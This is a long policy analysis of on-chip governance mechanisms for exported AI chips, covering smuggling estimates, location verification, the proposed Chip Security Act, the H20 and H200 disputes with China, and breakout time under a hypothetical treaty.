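Chipmakers can use the same AI tools to find flaws, and they have the advantage of searching before anyone else has the chip. They can also rule out some kinds of flaw with mathematical proofs about their code. Petrie and Aarne report that the security code on the small control processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs appears to have such proofs. An AI model may still find mistakes in the specification or in the circuits underneath, which these proofs don't cover.

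The chipmaker's advantage shrinks after the sale. A chip that leaves the factory in 2027 may still be working in 2031, when its owner can attack it with that year's AI models. An estimate of *F* from the year of sale is therefore likely to be too high for most of the chip's life. A government that wants a mechanism to last should rely more on the work an attacker has to repeat on every chip.

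## Whether imperfect safeguards stop smugglers, companies and smaller states

Supporters of early deployment often concede that a great power could break today's safeguards, but expect them to hold against everyone else. Smugglers, companies and smaller states have less money, fewer specialists and fewer chips to spread the cost of an attack over. But those limits matter only if evaders have to attack the safeguard, and smugglers have so far moved large numbers of chips to China without opening any of them.

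### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers take to China. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. That is about 2% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

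CNAS and Epoch AI have both built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. The models start from the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, which set a minimum. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. If the known schemes came to 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 at 50% and a million at 90%.

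The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites news reports that more than $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year at the same pace. This rough estimate includes only the trade that was reported.

A single company could change these totals. *Covert Compute*, the C4ADS study (Kondi 2026), traces the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and is already under American scrutiny. At the same price, that would be about 150,000 chips. If they all stayed where the importer declared them, they add nothing to the smuggling total, but if they all went on to China, they could account for a third of the two-year estimate.

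The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese firms order from foreign factories under false names. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. Safeguards on NVIDIA chips would not have affected those orders.

### Fake labels and dummy servers

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that all involved shell companies and false paperwork. Two prosecutions show that smugglers have needed little technology.

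In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors said that workers in American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a company that didn't exist. The shipping papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts.

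In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. The indictment alleges that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the group set out non-working replicas for inspectors to count. Someone allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers to move them to the replicas.

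These methods fool people who look at boxes and stickers, but they would not work against a server that requests a signature from each chip, because a replica has no secret key. So even a weak location check would force smugglers to extract keys or stop pretending that the chips are still there. The two cases don't show whether smugglers can extract keys, since nothing required them to try.

Smugglers respond to tracking they know about. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they think are likely to be diverted, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. In messages cited in one prosecution, the alleged smugglers reminded each other to search servers for trackers. Unlike a hidden tracker, which a careful smuggler can find and throw away, the key is part of the chip the smuggler wants to sell.

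### What CSET found about location checks

The September 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways to locate a chip. A regulator can send inspectors, have chips mailed in, inspect by video, rely on inventory software, or use geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, clues from the networks a chip connects to, and the timed replies described earlier, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

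CSET judged each method of locating chips by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, a regulator should be able to confirm the result without taking the owner's word, locate the chip precisely enough, trust that nobody has faked the result, and repeat the check throughout the chip's life. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

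IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a chip owner can stage a video inspection, perhaps with AI-generated footage. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says satellite signals are too weak to get through data center walls and easy to fake.

CSET researchers compared inspections with ping-based checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any scenario. Much of the difference is probably because an inspector has to travel back to learn whether last month's chips are still there, while a server can ping them every day at almost no extra cost. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, because a late reply doesn't show what happened to a chip.

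The IAPS estimate of under $1 million was for software alone, so the comparison doesn't mean that a ping-based system would be cheap. CSET's system also needs an independent operator for the servers, inspectors, and someone to keep track of where every chip should be.

CSET also thinks that earlier discussions paid too little attention to the weaknesses of location checks. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so someone could move a chip to a neighbouring data center undetected. They can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. IAPS adds that timed replies provide little information about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and haven't yet been switched on.

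CSET concludes that location verification would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says the added expense could deter some smuggling, but that "exactly how much is unknowable".

A lead is useful only if somebody follows it up. If a million exported chips had to answer a daily check, and one in a thousand failed to reply on any given day because of repairs or network faults, the regulator would get a thousand false alarms a day. If every smuggled chip had the check, smuggling at the estimated rate would add about 600 real alarms. But smugglers tend to move chips in large batches, and 2,400 chips that stopped replying together would stand out from scattered faults.

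The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few investigators. In 2024, it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the regulatory system meant to contain it. Without more investigators, better detection might mainly identify more missing chips that nobody looks for.

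CSET recommends letting companies use different methods at first, and BIS could then require whichever worked best. It also wants a single body, such as BIS or the chip designers, to know where every chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times. Otherwise each seller could say that a missing chip was somebody else's responsibility.

### NVIDIA's software and "potentially infeasible"

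*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool lets operators prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records support BIS audits. Making the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States turns a voluntary feature into a condition of doing business with NVIDIA. NVIDIA had already begun tying official partner status in Southeast Asia to a monitoring programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

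Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the new requirement, didn't say which chips it covers, and didn't say what would happen to an operator that refused. CSET's proposal would have an independent body certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA's arrangement creates such a conflict, because the company would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep.

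In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." NVIDIA's announcement makes that description hard to defend in its broadest sense. In May, Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that timed location checks had already been demonstrated on H100s. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, chips already have the communication hardware they need, so NVIDIA would only have to issue a firmware update.

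Representative Foster's account of NVIDIA's private view supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America reported that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment, so this rests on Foster's word. But the company's later decision to require its own tool makes his account more believable.

The association could still be right about a more demanding version of the claim. Having chips report their location is feasible, but nobody has shown that the reports would remain trustworthy across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to fake their location. The Chip Security Act doesn't clearly require anyone to show this.

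### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill mostly lets the Commerce Department decide how strong the safeguards must be. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the text in June as an addition to the House defence bill. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted them to a destination of concern. The text doesn't define "reliable", specify what kind of attacker the mechanism must withstand or set a minimum cost of evasion.

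The House committee's earlier version, which Rehman quotes, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's text instead ties the requirement to recommendations the department itself would send to Congress.

An exporter might comply without any new technology, because the definition of a security mechanism includes periodic statements from an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, as well as ping-based checks and on-site audits. The company would have to keep secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Relying on such statements may be reasonable for a large American cloud company's data center in Ireland, but it depends on the company's honesty and record-keeping.

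Other clauses also favour mechanisms that chipmakers can add quickly. The bill does not direct the department to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so the first rule would probably rely on software and keys that chips already have. The bill also lets the department vary its requirements by region and company, so officials could ask more of an unknown reseller in Malaysia than of an established cloud company in Norway.

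The department could also require companies to report any chip whose location they can't confirm after a reasonable time for repairs, along with any evidence of tampering. It would then question companies about missing replies even if nobody could prove that the chips had moved.

The strongest provision would require the department to study better mechanisms and report to Congress within two years, then annually for three more years. Each study must estimate what it would cost to tamper with the chips "at-scale", a figure that supporters of breakable safeguards have mostly failed to provide.

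If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the timetable would be:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Report to Congress on possible mechanisms |
| Late September 2027 | Publish proposed rules |
| End of December 2027 | Require a mechanism on exported chips |
| End of December 2028 | Complete the first study of stronger mechanisms |

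The department could then take up to two more years to require a stronger mechanism, or decide not to.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reproduces a July report that senators planned to include the bill in their version of the defence act. Rehman expected the final text in December. Senator Scott's approval on 3 December removed an obstacle to adding the export-control bills. Congress still has to pass the defence act, and the final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

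### What a smuggler would have to do

Suppose a shell company in Malaysia buys 2,400 chips that must answer a server in Singapore every day, then ships them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The company could leave a computer in Malaysia to forward the server's questions to Shenzhen and send back the signed answers. But the round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, while a chip actually in Malaysia could answer in about 5. To fake the location, the company would have to extract the chips' keys or find a flaw that lets a computer in Malaysia sign for them.

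It is much easier for the smuggler to let the chips stop answering. If the smuggler makes $10,000 on each of 2,400 chips, the shipment earns $24 million before expenses. The regulator might learn within a day that the chips had stopped answering, but by then they could be over the border. A shell company created for one deal would have no assets to fine and almost nothing to lose from detection, so its owners behave like overt adversaries, even though they have few of a state's resources.

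The check would be more useful against the businesses that supply such companies. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and the distributor wants to keep selling for years. Suppose distributors sold a new customer no more than 200 chips until those chips had answered the check correctly for six months. A smuggler who wanted 2,400 chips without waiting would need twelve shell companies instead of one. Each would need its own directors, premises and paperwork, giving investigators more chances to connect them.

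This supports CSET's conclusion that location checks produce leads and make smuggling harder. The checks would probably disrupt large, repeated smuggling more than single shipments. They would not disable a chip that had reached China, where its new owner could run it without responding to any server. FDD Action (2026) cites a Reuters report from February that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If the report is right, a location check might have revealed that the chips were missing, but it would not have stopped the training.

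### What a company would have to do

A cloud company with offices, customers and a bank account has much more to lose than a smuggler. The bill treats a breach as a violation of the main American export-control law, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $60,000 for a $30,000 chip. If the company thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost of the maximum fine is $12,000 per chip, more than the smuggler's $10,000 profit. Losing access to NVIDIA's next generation of chips could cost it far more.

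Such a company is unlikely to pay engineers to extract keys, because it can earn money from restricted customers more easily by renting them the chips over the internet. The chips stay in their permitted data center, so they pass every location check while a company in China uses them. NVIDIA says it is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide, as Stanciuc reports. Enforcing those rules requires finding out who the customers are, and better tamper protection would not help with that.

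A company can also dispute what the rules cover. In 2023, the disk maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei after the United States restricted such sales. Seagate had believed the restriction didn't apply to its drives. No technical safeguard would have prevented that mistake, since the company sold the drives openly.

The claim that breakable safeguards are enough is therefore strongest for companies. Signed reports and a large fine should deter most of them from tampering, even if a state laboratory could defeat the chip's safeguards. The remaining misconduct is mostly of kinds the chip was never designed to detect.

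### What a smaller state would have to do

Smaller states can obtain chips the way smugglers do. About 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian drug company, according to AI Frontiers. Location checks could have led investigators to the company, but Russia would still have had the chips.

An operating licence would be harder to get around, because the chips would stop working without a renewal unless the state could break the licence. Suppose unlocking each chip takes a week on a circuit-editing machine. A smaller state with ten machines would need about 15 years to unlock 8,000 chips, and the chips would be obsolete long before it finished. A great power might have the hundreds of machines and trained operators needed to finish within a year.

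A state's size matters much less if all the chips share a software flaw. Academics defeated Intel's and AMD's server protections in 2025 with equipment costing at most about $1,000, and many smaller states have universities capable of similar work. A state also may not need thousands of chips. A few dozen can run a powerful open-weight model, one that anyone can download, though training one takes far more. With ten machines, a state could unlock 50 chips in five weeks, too few for a large training run but possibly enough for a hacking unit.

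Some smaller states legally have large numbers of AI chips within their borders. If one of them seized a foreign company's data center, the chips would still report their approved location. The exporting government could block replacements, which would matter more each year as the seized chips aged. But only a safeguard that could stop the chips from running, such as an operating licence, would limit their use in the meantime.

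### When someone else sells the break

So far, each evader has had to find its own way past the safeguard. The main objection to relying on breakable safeguards against weaker parties is that they could buy a bypass instead. A great power or private company that found a flaw could sell the method or give it to an ally.

Phone-unlocking tools show how widely such methods can spread. In 2021, the Israeli company Cellebrite reported about 6,700 customers in more than 140 countries. Few of the police forces among them could have worked out how to unlock a modern phone themselves. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells software that secretly takes control of phones, reported 60 customers in 40 countries the same year.

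Sellers of unlocking tools don't have to reveal how the tools work. To protect its product, Grayshift limited its $15,000 device to 300 phones, required an internet connection, and made the device work only on the network where the customer first set it up. Someone selling a way to unlock AI chips could use similar restrictions to charge by the chip and keep the method secret.

Powerful hacking tools also spread beyond their original customers. In March 2026, Google's security researchers described Coruna, a set of tools for breaking into iPhones. They had first seen a surveillance company's customer using parts of it, then a suspected Russian espionage group using it, and then criminals in China. In October 2025, a former manager at Trenchant, a company that develops hacking tools for the American government and its allies, pleaded guilty to selling secret components to a Russian broker.

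Being able to buy an attack matters most to the smallest evaders, because they have the fewest chips over which to spread the cost of developing one. A smuggler with 500 chips who spent $30 million developing an attack would pay $60,000 per chip. If somebody sold the same attack for $500,000, the smuggler would pay $1,000 per chip, and unlocking the chips would become profitable. A smaller state with 8,000 chips would save less per chip by buying, since developing the attack would cost it only $3,750 per chip.

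A great power that finds a flaw has reasons not to share it. Each new user makes the flaw more likely to be discovered, and the chipmaker might then repair it in its next chips. A state saving a flaw for a treaty dispute would be reckless to sell it to smugglers. Coruna didn't work on iPhones with the latest software, so Apple's repairs limited what its later buyers could do.

Secrecy doesn't protect every chip, however. A private company that sells unlocking tools makes money only if people use them, and it may accept that a method will last only a year or two. The owner of a smuggled chip can also refuse to install a fix. Once someone has found a flaw in a generation of chips, the price of exploiting it may fall as more sellers learn about it, while chips already in the wrong hands remain vulnerable.

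Laboratory attacks are harder to resell than software exploits, which anyone can copy in seconds. Instructions for cutting circuits don't supply the machines or skilled operators needed to do it on thousands of chips. A great power could offer the work as a service, but it would have little reason to tie up its scarce machines on others' chips. The customer would also have to send its chips to the laboratory, wait for them and accept that some would come back ruined.

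This protection is weakest for chips smuggled into China, because the Chinese government's own laboratories could unlock them if it thought that worthwhile, and no one would have to sell the method. A safeguard that would stop a smuggler acting alone might therefore fail once the chips reach China, so an operating licence for chips at high risk of diversion there should be strong enough to resist a state laboratory.

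The Commerce Department could account for the resale of attacks in the estimate that the Chip Security Act would require. The cost of developing an attack would be a reasonable estimate for a great power, but could be far too high for a smuggler who can buy one. The department could also ask what brokers would charge for a working method and whether a buyer could use it without a laboratory.

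## Whether breakable controls provoke states into a concentrated effort to defeat them

A rival state that would otherwise leave its chips alone may set up a dedicated programme to defeat their controls once a foreign government can track or stop the chips. If the programme succeeds, the country that deployed the controls ends up worse off than if it had never relied on them.

Let *G* be what the deploying country gains if the control holds, *L* what it loses if a rival breaks it, and *p* the chance of a break. On average, the control is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*. If *L* is three times *G*, perhaps because the country held back its own AI projects, the control is worth having only if *p* is below 25%.

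Suppose a rival's ordinary spying would give it a 15% chance of breaking the control, making the control worth 0.4 × *G*. If deployment provoked a special programme that doubled the chance to 30%, the control's value would fall to −0.2 × *G*. A rise from 5% to 10% would still leave it worth 0.6 × *G*. If the country gave up nothing in return for the control, *L* is close to zero.

### Five ways to respond

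A state whose chips carry a control can break the control, buy chips without it, rent computing abroad, make its own chips, or refuse to buy controlled chips. Chinese buyers already use most of these options to get around ordinary export controls.

Buying chips without hardware controls is easy while nearly all chips lack them. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures. Reuters found about $3.2 billion in projects tied to restricted NVIDIA processors, including the H100 and H200. The total includes planned projects as well as completed installations, so it overstates what China has received.

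Renting lets a company use chips that never enter its country. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that NVIDIA had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which still lets them earn up to 49% there. Another route is to own a company abroad that buys the chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of NVIDIA's customers in California have Chinese owners.

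A state can also reduce how much computing it needs. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that Tencent had done this with its Hunyuan-Large model, which ran on H20s, weaker chips that American rules then allowed NVIDIA to sell to China. Tencent made up for some of the weakness with better software and modelling techniques.

A state's incentive to break a control depends on what the control does. It has little reason to break a location check on chips it already holds, since they work even if they don't respond to the check. It has a much stronger reason to defeat an operating licence requirement, since the chips stop working without a valid licence.

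### When breaking is the cheapest option

If a state has alternatives, an unlocked chip is worth no more to it than the cheapest alternative would cost. Suppose it could rent an equivalent chip abroad for $15,000 a year, or about $1.70 an hour, and that an attack on its own locked chips would cost $100 million to develop, plus $5,000 of work per chip.

The chips also age while the engineers develop the attack. If the locked chips have three useful years left, which is within the range Petrie and Aarne cite, each year of development removes a third of what the state could gain.

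| Time needed to develop the attack | Rent saved per chip | Rent saved after unlocking costs | Chips needed to recover $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $30,000 | $25,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 years | $15,000 | $10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.5 years | $7,500 | $2,500 | 40,000 |
| 2.75 years | $3,750 | −$1,250 | No number is enough |

Breaking the locks costs least per chip for a state that holds many locked chips and can find an attack quickly. A state with a few thousand chips would do better to rent computing power. Breaking becomes more worthwhile if the same attack also works on the next generation, because the state can then spread the cost over newer chips that will stay useful for longer.

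An exporter that closes the other routes makes breaking the controls more attractive. If the rent doubled to $30,000 a year, an attack that took two and a half years would pay off with 10,000 chips instead of 40,000. The United States is closing some of those routes. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that a November rule requires American licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. In the same month, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

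The calculation also assumes that the state wants ordinary computing. Under a treaty that limited the largest training runs in every country, the state could not legally exceed the limit by renting chips. If it also had few chips outside the treaty, breaking the control might be its only way to cheat in secret.

### The H20 dispute

China's reaction to the H20 is the best-known case of a state objecting to controls on AI chips. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of NVIDIA's stronger chips. The US government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July.

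On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into some chips and devices, and suggested using domestic products for the most sensitive posts. Two days later, the White House published an AI plan that recommended using location verification on advanced chips. Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act since May.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. The regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material, but identified no particular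 flaw.

NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued that chips should never have such features. It said a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that users could not control and hackers could exploit.

NVIDIA's example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher working without a state's resources, found that users could keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip checked the government's access data with a 16-bit checksum, so a forger needed about 65,000 random guesses, or roughly 42 minutes, to produce data that passed. Most customers didn't buy the chip, and the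 government eventually gave up on it.

The summons carried little direct punishment. Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company under the relevant laws at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. China opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023. On 21 May it announced that Micron had failed, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products.

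Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 without announcing such a review. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms in the previous few weeks. The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work.

### From the H20 to the H200

The dispute then moved to the H200, a more powerful chip that the United States had barred from China. The Trump administration allowed sales to approved Chinese customers in late 2025, and Beijing imposed limits of its own. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips must stay outside mainland China.

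AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is more than the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025 combined. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but Beijing had not approved bulk imports. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training AI models but should favour Chinese processors for running finished ones.

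On 17 November NVIDIA said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) put the previous quarter's licensed sales there at $2.4 billion. According to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026), a December commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Beijing wants to push NVIDIA out eventually but needs its chips for now.

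### Breaking, avoiding or refusing

In the H20 dispute, Beijing was reacting to an American proposal. The H20 had no known on-chip control, so the dispute is not evidence of an effort to break one. At most, it suggests that the prospect of tracking can lead a state to refuse a chip before anyone has installed the feature.

Even that reading is uncertain, because Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism grew after American officials publicly called the H20 a fourth-rank product and said that selling it would hold back Huawei. The August 2025 notices were strictest about government work, which fits a fear of spying. The 2026 limits fit industrial policy better, because officials allowed American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, even though a chip with a backdoor could expose the whole model during training.

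The stockpile in Hong Kong also suggests that Beijing doesn't yet value extra computing highly enough to unlock chips one at a time. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or over $100,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Companies badly wanted chips at that price, but their government was leaving 600,000 working ones in Hong Kong. Beijing could still have a secret programme to study NVIDIA's security, but nothing in its public behaviour points to one.

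Ansari predicts that importing states will resist remote disablement because it gives chip-producing countries power over them. The H20 dispute supports this prediction, though resistance there only required refusing the chip. Letting outside experts check the design, as the FlexHEG researchers propose, could calm fears of spying. It would do much less for a buyer who objects to an operating licence, because the licence openly gives a foreign government the power to stop the chip.

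A refusal to buy harms an exporter only if the exporter wanted the sale. An American official who wants fewer advanced chips in China would count 600,000 undelivered ones as a success, but NVIDIA and any official who hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware would count them as a failure.

### A model in which strict controls backfire

Ansari cites a 2026 game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues. As he summarises it, a government chooses how strictly to enforce its controls, regulated firms bear the cost of complying, and a rival nation can circumvent the controls or develop its own technology. Very lenient controls let circumvention continue, and very strict ones can speed up the rival's innovation. The most effective controls lie in between, with compliance costs that firms can manage.

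A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strict controls could backfire. Suppose a rival state wants 500,000 chips a year, and building an industry to supply them would cost it an extra $10 billion a year. If mild controls add $5,000 to the price of each chip through smuggling and middlemen, they cost the rival $2.5 billion a year, and it keeps buying. If strict controls add $50,000 per chip, they cost it $25 billion a year. Building its own industry is then cheaper, and loosening the controls later would not undo that investment.

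An on-chip control could either reduce or increase a rival state's incentive to build its own chips. If the exporter adds an operating licence to chips it would otherwise ban, the rival gets more computing than before and has less reason to build its own. The rival has more reason to do so if the licence is added to chips the exporter already sells freely, because it could then lose the use of them.

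Suppose the rival expects a 20% chance each year that the exporter will stop renewing the licences. A chip with three useful years would then provide about 1.95 years of work on average, so paying $30,000 for it is like paying $46,000 for a chip without the risk. For 500,000 chips, the difference is about $8 billion a year, slightly less than the cost of a domestic industry. At a 30% chance it would be about $14 billion, and the rival would build its own industry. An exporter that withholds licences only under narrow, published conditions should therefore give the rival less reason to build than one that uses licences as a general threat.

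The model supports only part of the provocation argument. In it, strict controls lead the rival to make its own technology rather than attack the exporter's. The model also concerns export controls in general, so applying it to features inside a chip is an extrapolation. China's effort to make its own chips also began before the controls that supposedly provoked it. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad American restrictions on AI chips.

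### Attacks that would have come anyway

States attack the security of commercial chips for reasons unrelated to hardware governance. NVIDIA's chips process valuable models and data in American data centers, and the secure boot and attestation features that a governance mechanism would use also protect those models and data. A foreign intelligence service that wanted them would have reason to look for flaws in these features even if no one required a location check.

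The best-documented programme of this kind targeted the iPhone. In 2015 the news site The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described a multi-year effort by researchers working with the CIA to defeat Apple's security. The researchers studied physical and non-invasive ways to extract the keys that protect an iPhone's software and data, and presented their work at a secret annual conference. The documents did not show how well the methods worked. The researchers wanted access to other people's phones, and Apple's security did not restrict the American government's use of its own.

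The Intercept also reported that British and American agencies had broken into the networks of Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, to steal the cards' encryption keys. Gemalto concluded that the operation had probably taken place but denied that it could have led to a large-scale theft of keys. Stealing keys from the maker would have taken far less effort than attacking the cards one at a time.

Neither case involved a state attacking a restriction on its own equipment. GPS comes closer, although the restriction was in the satellites' signal rather than in a chip. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal inaccurate, so receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres. Users got around this without breaking the encrypted military signal. They placed a receiver at a known location, measured its error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The European Union later built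 its own satellite system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on the American one.

Spies would search for firmware flaws anyway, so deploying the controls should add little to that search. It should add more to the work of opening chips in bulk, because spies may need to compromise only one device, while a state whose chips have locked needs to unlock thousands. Nobody would develop a fast way to cut out thousands of Petrie's security blocks if no chip contained them. Provocation therefore matters least for class breaks, the most dangerous kind of attack.

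An operating licence could still create a new target for sabotage. If chips in American data centers needed the same renewals as exported ones, an attacker who blocked the renewals could eventually stop them all. NVIDIA's warning about hackers applies most strongly to this case. The United States could exempt domestic chips, but smugglers could then buy them and ship them abroad.

### How to tell provocation from ordinary spying

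Showing that a control provoked a state's attack programme requires an estimate of what the state would have done without the control. Intelligence agencies could record how much effort rivals put into breaking NVIDIA's security before any mandate begins, and then look for a change. A rise might still have another cause, such as the growing value of AI models, so it would help to compare attacks on chips that carry the control with attacks on similar chips that don't. If both rose equally, the control probably wasn't responsible.

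The part of the chip under attack is also a clue to the attacker's motive. Code that reads a customer's data from memory is useful to a spy, while code that resets a licence meter is useful mainly to someone who wants to use locked chips. A flaw in secure boot would serve both purposes, so finding that a rival has one would not reveal its motive.

Equipment purchases may be the clearest evidence that a state intends to defeat a control at scale. A laboratory studying a few chips might need ten circuit-editing machines, and a state would have little reason to buy thousands of them for spying. An agency that saw such a large order, or a sudden recruitment of trained operators, could reasonably infer that intent.

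If the Chip Security Act becomes law this December, agencies would have about a year to record states' existing efforts to defeat chip controls before exported chips had to carry a mechanism. But the first mechanisms would probably only verify location, so if a state started no special programme to defeat them, that would be weak evidence about how it would respond to an operating licence.

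## How much time a breakable mechanism buys

A state needs time to defeat the controls on its chips, and other governments can use part of that time to respond. Nuclear negotiators call the whole period breakout time. During the talks that produced the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, it meant how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. American officials put that at two to three months and wanted a deal to extend it to at least a year. Iran agreed to enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges and to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium.

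Those limits were meant to give inspectors time to notice a violation and other governments time to impose sanctions or use force, though they did not make a bomb impossible. The extra months disappeared after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By 2024, American officials were estimating a breakout time of one or two weeks.

### From centrifuges to chips

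For AI chips, breakout time is the time between a state's decision to break the rules and a result that others can no longer undo, such as a finished AI system far more powerful than the agreement allows. In that time, the state has to find a way to bypass the mechanism, do so on enough chips, and then train or run the system.

In an example with invented numbers, a state has 100,000 locked chips, and its engineers need four months to find an attack that works. Its laboratories then unlock 20,000 chips a month, so converting all of them takes five months. Training takes another three months, so the breakout time is 12 months. Inspectors raise the alarm two months into the conversion, at month 6, which leaves a response window of six months. If other governments need three months to respond, they finish at month 9, three months before training ends.

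If the engineers instead find the attack in secret, before the state has decided whether to use it, breakout takes eight months from the decision instead of 12. The alarm comes at month 2 and the response is complete at month 5, so the other governments still have three months to spare. They lose no time because they didn't see the search in the first case either. A search they can't see delays the violator without giving them any warning.

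A difficult search therefore adds no usable time to a government's safety margin unless its spies discover the search. The government has only the time between the first sign of a violation and the finished system. That time depends on how the state carries out the conversion. In each case below, the alarm comes two months after the state unlocks its first chip, and the response takes three months.

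| How the state proceeds | Months from first unlocked chip to finished system | Response window (months) | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks 20,000 chips a month, then trains | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Unlocks 40,000 chips a month, then trains | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Unlocks 20,000 chips a month and trains on them as they become available | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Unlocks every chip at once through a shared flaw | 3 | 1 | −2 |

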